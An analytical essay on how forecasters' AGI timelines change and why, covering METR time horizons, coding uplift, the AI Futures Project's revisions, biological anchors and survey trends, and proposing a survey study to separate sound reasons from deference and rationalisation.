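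The choice of tasks matters even below that limit. According to Redwood Research, time horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, while those on easily checked tasks are about twenty times longer. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of three to five hours on ordinary company work and 200 hours on easily checked projects. The longest of these horizons is 40 to 60 times the shortest, a difference of about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more generally that the benchmark's design doesn't justify how heavily people rely on it.

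The AI Futures Project had two complaints of its own: nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and the date depends heavily on whether the trend speeds up. Both had come up in the argument over its first model. A member of the group had written in a reply on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a forum page of brief posts, that the group included an accelerating curve mainly for conceptual reasons. A new data point on METR's chart could therefore give the group little reason to drop that curve.

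The group therefore began to extrapolate AI companies' revenue as well and, as its favourite method, coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed up software engineers at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

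Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

But current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4. If Kokotajlo had used 1.2, the same calculation would have given May 2029, and with 4 it would have given September 2027. A newer problem for METR's studies, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much work they get done.

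The group changed its main evidence but kept its date, which could look suspicious. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave similar dates. He described the methods as independent and became slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they already had views about the date. The group admits that these views may have subconsciously biased it. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland saw the output of the simpler uplift model before he set his. Kokotajlo also based his doubling time for uplift partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. A reasonable change to one input can move the date by 20 months, so the three methods could agree because of the inputs chosen, even if nobody intended it.

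It still seems more likely that the group changed its reasons in good faith. People who switch reasons to protect a date do so when the old reason stops supporting it, and METR's trend still supported an early date. The group also kept time horizons as one of its three methods. Someone looking for flattering evidence would be unlikely to give uplift the most weight, as the group did. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted for that point, one of the scenario's worst results. Revenue was at 80%, and one of the group's members replied that it had since overtaken the prediction. For revenue, the group assumed growth of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. The lower assumption pushes the date later.

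So the switch to a different measure is weak evidence of rationalising. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence for the predicted date than Kokotajlo thought.

### The surprise of November 2026

The hardest test so far came three months later, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive of the three versions of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

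The forecasts moved a long way. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. He and his co-authors on the update all now expected one during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August they had judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By METR's estimate, the speed-up from AI was now five months ahead of the scenario.

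To get a new date from the old model, Lifland and colleagues reran it unchanged and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Their median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because this meant the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

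The model had given very low probabilities to the futures that survive this filtering, and a surprise that big is also a reason to doubt the model. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

Still, the group had said what it expected, saw something else, and changed its forecast by a year or more, as people do when their stated reasons affect their forecasts. But the evidence pointed towards the date that had made the group famous. The change later in 2025 is better evidence that its members will accept unwelcome results, even if a new model caused most of it.

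Other people revised their forecasts at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects revisions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others. When one finding moves many forecasters together, they probably share a premise, in this case that automated research brings everything else closer. But forecasters who were deferring to someone else's judgement would also move together. METR's public version left out some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions, and Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on bottlenecks, where most objections to automated research begin.

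Zvi thought many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to respond to the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting rapid acceleration for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. But METR has less to gain from such claims than AI companies do, so its report deserved more weight. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

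In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* drew the opposite lesson from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Naam blames the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, and Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures, so both findings could be correct. Anyone who moved their forecast to 2027 because of METR's report should explain why OpenAI's figures don't move it part of the way back.

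### Biological anchors

Forecasters were using the brain's computing power to predict when AGI would arrive long before METR existed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* traces the method to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a brain rather than run one. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power, and her median was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

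Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that calculations of this kind have so many uncertain inputs that they produce whatever date already seems reasonable. The four predictions were for 22, 41, nearly 30 and 30 years ahead. That spread supports part of his objection, because one family of methods can produce very different dates, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the date first.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later blamed one of the report's inputs, how fast algorithms improve. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective computing power than today's best model used, and the physical computing power in the largest training runs doubles every year. AGI is 14.5 years away if better algorithms multiply effective computing power by a further 1.3 each year, and 7.7 years away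 if they multiply it by a further 3.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer. On this account, if she had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded sensible again, without intending to deceive anyone. As evidence, the commenter cited Cotra's own description of her 2022 revision. She said it came mostly from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and not from events, yet it moved in the same direction as opinion around her.

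Alexander answered that he had considered this and come to believe it less. He said only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom over the input that mattered most. She had rounded its figure down, but rounding it up would still have given a date that was far too late. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision made about five separate changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them was simply a higher figure for algorithms, so she must have had room to get an earlier date in 2020.

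Both points can be true. Cotra could choose some of her inputs freely, but she had little freedom over the one that caused most of the error. The 2022 revision also came before ChatGPT, and so before the largest shift in opinion. A forecaster can also find a real mistake just by thinking, as the one who compared himself with Lifland did. The commenter conceded that the social explanation is worryingly hard to disprove. If social pressure did shape the 2020 date, it made the date too late, which counts against the view that such pressure only produces short timelines.

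### Forecasts that move the other way

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Over the same period, AI systems reached the top of one hard benchmark after another, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier.

The question's rules explain some of this. It resolves when a single system passes a fixed list of tests. The tests include a Turing test, puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, school-level mathematics, and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system must learn within a limited amount of play. Progress on research mathematics therefore hardly affects when the question resolves. Someone also has to care enough to run every test on one system, so forecasters who doubt that anyone will do so soon should give a late date, however capable AI becomes.

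The passing of time explains more of the change. If the chance of the event in any given month stays the same, the median is always the same distance away, so it moves one month later for each month in which the event doesn't happen. The Metaculus median was 20 months away in August 2025. Even with no news, it would have moved to March 2028 eleven months later. Only the remaining five months of the change need another cause, such as new forecasters joining or existing ones losing confidence.

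The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier each time. Sarma and colleagues report the first two, and AI Impacts published the third in September 2026.

| Year of survey | Machines can do every task | Wait | Machines can do every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

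The waits shrank in similar proportions, by 37% and then 25% for tasks, and by 35% and then 20% for occupations. People who answered differently worded questions seem to have reacted about equally to the same news. Most of them don't expect AGI soon, so neither believers nor doubters are alone in responding to evidence. However, each survey reached a different set of researchers, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A five-year change therefore means little unless the organisers kept the wording fixed.

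### When a date stays put

Ruth's forecast could stay the same for a year because she ignores evidence or because the evidence cancels out. Suppose she starts at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. Discovering an error in METR's chart might halve her odds, lowering her forecast to 43%, and strong revenue figures might then double them, bringing it back to 60%. If her friend asks only for the number at the start and end of the year, he hears 60% both times.

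In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead, a co-author with Kokotajlo and Lifland, weighed evidence for both earlier and later dates. He thought the model left out some evidence for earlier dates, including a test in which an AI matched expert humans at choosing promising research, and higher spending than the model assumed. He also thought AI's unreliable judgement might hold back coding, and that unknown problems would probably cause delay. On balance, he cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. If the two sides had been equal, he would have published the model's 70%, and it would have looked as if he had considered nothing new.

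A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. Before the 2026 data came in, the AI Futures Project told a reader that it would probably become slightly more confident if a year of evidence left its dates unchanged or moved them earlier. It said it might become less confident if the dates moved later, because the probability would spread over more years. In August the dates moved slightly earlier, and the group reported feeling somewhat more confident.

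Most published revisions also come from people who regularly publish them. Someone who expected AGI by 2025, was wrong, and stopped talking about it leaves no record of having changed their mind.

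## What study could tell the explanations apart?

Researchers could test these forecasts without waiting for news. They could put a fixed set of questions to a larger and more ordinary group than the people who publish dates for AGI, and ask what each person would believe if their reasons no longer held. The study would need little money and no new technology. The main difficulties would be wording the questions and getting people to answer a long list of odd ones.

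### Whom to ask, and about what

The sample has to include people who don't expect AGI soon, so that Berkson's paradox doesn't distort the pattern of reasons. It also needs people who don't work on AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who study AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. A study of reasons could use the same five groups and add a random sample of AI conference authors.

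Some of these groups will contain few believers. If one conference author in ten expects AGI within ten years, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 believers, and the estimated share of them who accept a given reason will have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 believers and reduce the margin to about 10 points.

The study should have every participant forecast the same thing, which is difficult. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this definition dumb and answered a question they preferred. A writer at the forecasting company FutureSearch, who tracks well-known forecasters' AGI dates, admits that using a single definition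 for all the forecasts fits some of them poorly.

The study could define AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals. But it should ask whether such a system will exist, and leave out the institute's condition that most panelists agree it does. Participants who dislike this definition could add a second forecast using their own, so that they don't substitute it in the first forecast without saying so.

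Respondents first give their probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, 2036 and 2050. The researchers ask for reasons afterwards, because writing out a case can change people's views, as it did for Bem and McConnell's essay writers. They should ask two open questions, one about what first led the person to this view and one about the best argument for it.

### Reasons, conditions and contacts

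Next, everyone would rate every reason on the same list, whether or not they had mentioned it. The list would contain the nine kinds of reason that people give for short timelines, the claim that present methods are enough, and an entry for "a reason I would rather not describe". Ratings from everyone would avoid a gap found in *Big Picture AI Safety*, where seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models and four expected something quite different. The other six are missing from those counts, since not every topic came up in every interview.

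For each reason, respondents say how likely it is to be sound and what they would forecast if it were their only reason. The forecast shows whether that reason alone is enough for them to expect AGI soon. The researchers could also slip in a few arguments for early AGI that contain a clear mistake. Someone who welcomes any argument for an early date will tend to rate these highly too.

Respondents would then make conditional forecasts, giving a new probability assuming that each reason fails on its own, and another assuming that all of them fail together. Nine reasons can hold or fail in 512 combinations, too many to ask everyone about, so each person would also get a few of the other combinations at random.

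The wording of the questions has to separate losing evidence for AGI soon from gaining evidence against it. If METR had scored its tasks wrongly, Ruth should ignore the chart, but if the doubling stopped, she would have evidence against AGI soon. Researchers should therefore ask her what she would think if a piece of evidence turned out to be worthless, or if a claim, such as the one about present methods, were false.

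To measure deference, the researchers ask respondents to name up to five people whose views on AGI they take seriously, then ask those people for their forecasts. Respondents' own guesses about these forecasts aren't reliable enough to use instead. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public forecast when AI would have subjective experience, and guessed the median answers of both groups. When the question gave a date and asked for a probability, both groups guessed that both groups' timelines were earlier than they were. When it gave a probability and asked for a year, the median guess about a person's own group was accurate. Respondents also make one more conditional forecast, which is what they would think if everyone they named now expected AGI after 2050.

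Six months later, the same people answer the same questions again. This second round matters most for testing deference, because people also choose to follow those who already agree with them. Suppose two respondents both start at 50%, but the people the first one follows average 70% and the people the second one follows average 30%. If both respondents then move toward the people they follow, influence is a better explanation than their choice of whom to follow.

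| Measure | Overdetermination | Shared crux | Selection | Deference | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of reasons | Believers accept several and find each sufficient | Believers prefer different arguments but accept the same premise | The wider sample has a different pattern of reasons | Ratings hardly predict the forecast | Believers like even the flawed arguments |
| One reason fails | Small shift | Small shift, except for one claim that moves nearly everyone a lot | Large shift, from a different reason in each person | Small shift | Small shift |
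| All reasons fail | Large fall | Large fall, mostly because of the one claim | Large fall | Small fall unless contacts change their minds | Little movement |
| Contacts' forecasts | Add little once the reasons are known | Add little | Add little | Predict the forecast | Add little |
| Six months later | Forecasts move if several reasons have weakened | Forecasts move together after news about the premise | Averages move when the membership changes | Forecasts follow contacts' changes | Reasons change and dates don't |

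Overdetermination and rationalisation make the same predictions in much of this table. Both predict that believers will endorse many reasons and barely react to losing one. They make different predictions about what happens when believers lose all their reasons, and about the flawed arguments.

### Four people at 70%

Suppose four respondents, Nadia, Felix, Greta and Hugo, each give a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. All four mention the same three arguments: METR's time horizons, porby's point that other network designs could take over if one stalls, and the claim that existing hardware matches the brain. The first rows of the table show their answers as these arguments are removed one after another. The next two rows show their answers when the arguments are restored and something else is changed. The last column gives the average for a group of 100 people, of whom 30 answer like Nadia,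 40 like Felix, 20 like Greta and 10 like Hugo.

| Assumption | Nadia | Felix | Greta | Hugo | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Time horizons are worthless as evidence | 67% | 66% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| The argument from other designs fails too | 57% | 63% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| The argument from hardware fails too | 12% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 48% |
| Arguments restored, but present methods aren't enough | 64% | 20% | 60% | 66% | 46% |
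| Arguments restored, but the people they follow expect AGI after 2050 | 66% | 67% | 35% | 67% | 60% |
| Everything above at once | 8% | 12% | 25% | 65% | 19% |

Nadia has more reasons than she needs for her belief. If she gives up one argument, her forecast falls by 3 points, and if she gives up two, she still thinks AGI is more likely than not. Felix could give up all three and his forecast would barely change, because it depends on present methods being enough. Greta mostly adopts other people's views.

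Greta's answers also show how deference can hide a shared crux. Suppose she defers to Felix. She says that if present methods turned out not to be enough, she would lower her estimate only to 60%. But Felix would lower his to 20%, and once she heard that, she would probably lower hers much further. The researchers would miss this unless they also interviewed Felix.

Hugo's answers are what we would expect if he were rationalising, but he may instead have an honest hunch from years of watching new models appear, or a reason that wasn't on the list. The researchers should ask him what would bring his forecast below 30%. If he can name something, they can add it to the next round. If his hunch comes from experience, it should also change when a new model is much better or worse than he expected. His ratings of the flawed arguments would also help tell these explanations apart.

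The group average is misleading because it hides two distinct sets of answers. If present methods aren't enough, forty people say 20% and the other sixty say between 60% and 66%. The average falls to 46%, which wrongly suggests that people in the group all depend moderately on present methods being enough. A study should therefore publish each person's answers, or at least how they are distributed.

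One person's belief can also depend on both a crux and deference. Ruth's crux is her claim about present methods, but her estimate might also fall to 40% if the two colleagues she admires changed their minds. These effects overlap, so we can't split her belief into a percentage from each.

The researchers have to compare samples to detect selection, because the four are all believers and so can't reveal it. If 60% of believers at an AI safety conference relied on time horizons and 5% on revenue, compared with 25% and 30% of believers in the random sample, the conference would be a poor guide to why people in general expect AGI soon.

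### Where the answers could mislead

The most serious weakness is that people may misjudge how they would react. Felix says his forecast would fall to 20%, but when he actually sees the bad news, he might find a reason to dismiss it. The remedy is to give randomly chosen respondents a strong, genuine criticism of one reason, give the rest an unrelated text, and compare how the two groups' forecasts change.

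Few criticisms persuade anyone completely, so the researchers should also ask how much respondents still believe the claim. Felix starts out 80% sure that present methods are enough, and gives AGI an 82.5% chance if they are:

0.8 × 82.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 70%

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a claim he gives as a reason for expecting AGI soon. He says the chance of AGI soon is 82.5% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, which makes his overall forecast 70%. If a critique then lowers his confidence in the claim to 60%, his forecast should fall to 57.5%. If it stays at 70%, his earlier answers overstated how much the claim matters to his forecast.

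Reasons also overlap. If two arguments both use METR's measurements, removing one leaves the other with the same data, so both look dispensable. The study can remove the data instead of the argument, by asking for a forecast that assumes all METR's measurements are worthless. The random combinations of failed reasons also help, because they show which pairs matter much more together than separately.

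Assuming that one claim is false can change how likely a respondent thinks other claims are. If time horizons stopped doubling, Felix might become only 50% sure that present methods are enough. His forecast would then fall to about 51%, although time horizons matter little to him directly. After each assumption, respondents should therefore re-estimate how likely the other main claims are. This makes the questionnaire longer, so each person might do it for only two or three assumptions.

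An hour of questioning can also change people's minds, and so can the passing of time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than one. A study of reasons needs a comparison group who give only their forecasts in both rounds. Without that group, researchers will mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of the questions.

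Small samples are a problem because the differences may be modest. Suppose changes in forecasts over six months have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each:

16 × (15 / 5)² = 144

Testing four texts would therefore require nearly 600 readers. With 22 readers per text, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Pooling several panels and measuring each person's change from their starting point would both help.

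Researchers could use news instead of assigned reading to test people's answers. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every tracked forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Like the revisions of November 2026, these could reflect either a shared crux or deference. They would be more informative if the forecasters had said beforehand which results would change their dates, and by how much. If someone had said that a new METR figure wouldn't matter, then changed their date a week after three friends changed theirs, they were probably following their friends.

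Some forecasters already commit themselves in part by registering predictions for the year ahead. They did so for 2025, and again for AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The typical forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

But a registered prediction doesn't commit anyone to changing their mind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* considers why forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when the best scores were nearer 80%. It concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the miss, though some individuals perhaps should. This may well be right, but it is easy to decide afterwards that a miss was unimportant. Respondents should also write down what AGI forecast they would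 give if the score came in below, say, 85%, and the researchers should keep the answer sealed until the score is known.

### The nearest studies so far

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. They discussed when, if ever, the researchers expected very general AI, and two arguments that it could be dangerous: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will resist being shut down.

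About five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask about the interview's effects (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). Of the 82 who replied, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a no, about 43% of the original 97 reported a lasting effect, which is a lot for one conversation.

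It is less clear what changed. Researchers could answer the follow-up question only with yes or no, and weren't asked which belief had changed or in which direction. Most of the arguing was about danger, so many of the changes probably had nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. There was also no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed.

The interviews also broke the rule about recording the forecast first. Before asking about timing, Gates usually gave a short version of the argument from scaling, describing the progress from 2012 to GPT-3 and what might follow if money, talent and better hardware kept coming. At some point in the interviews, 30 people said that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. Somebody checked the order in four of those nine cases and found that the date came later, so these people may have been changing their minds as they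 talked.

Gates found that people who said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind about something were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people. It's therefore worth asking the same question at the end of each interview in a study of timelines. Gates also found that a person's AGI timeline didn't predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to recruit people with long timelines and argue with them.

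Gates also published anonymised transcripts from the 83 researchers who agreed, on a page called *Interviews*. Somebody could count the reasons they gave for their dates, though those reasons would predate ChatGPT.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, assigned arguments at random. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 took part. Each read one of four short texts: part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the risks of AI, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

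The ratings hardly moved, and Field found no significant effect of any text. This is a little surprising, because parts of *Situational Awareness* had impressed Sotala. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, about 22 per text. Among the readers who explained their resistance in written comments, one complained that the author extrapolated naively from a graph, and another compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's.

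Field didn't ask participants when they expected AGI, but one of the nine statements was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which is close to Ruth's premise. Only 27% of participants agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics averaged 2.40 and AI safety researchers 3.57. The safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample, but if the gap held up in a larger one, it would suggest that the groups most often asked about AGI differ from others in AI on this premise.

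Gates asked people whether they had changed their minds, while Field compared people's ratings before and after. People can be wrong about whether their views have moved, so the two studies don't show that conversation changes minds and reading doesn't. A new study should use both measures with the same people.

The largest experiment tested dates rather than arguments. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Some read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group saw no date. The date made little difference to when people thought jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing work, and the researchers suggest this may be because it sounded more believable.

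This tests deference, and the public mostly didn't defer. Ruth still might, because she admired her colleagues and saw them every day, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read about unnamed experts once.

Another randomised trial, *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), may soon add evidence. It covers beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, and is planned to end on September 30, 2026. The public registration contains no results and leaves out the design so that participants can't find it.

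### What nobody has tried

Large samples, fixed definitions, written reasons and repeated surveys all exist already. But no study seems to have asked people for their AGI forecast with each of their reasons removed, and then with all of them removed. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration came closest, but its forecasts were about catastrophe and were conditional on future events. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to policymakers, mainly to learn how timelines would change under different investments or diplomatic choices.

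Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of forecasters whose views they follow and then collected forecasts from the people they named. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people with short timelines read a randomly chosen argument against one of their reasons and researchers measured how much their predicted dates changed.

The conditional questions would be the easiest place to start. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds of the institute's expert panel, and experts could easily give ten more numbers in one round. The institute could also take each factor that panelists have said would enable AGI by 2040 and ask them for a new date without it.
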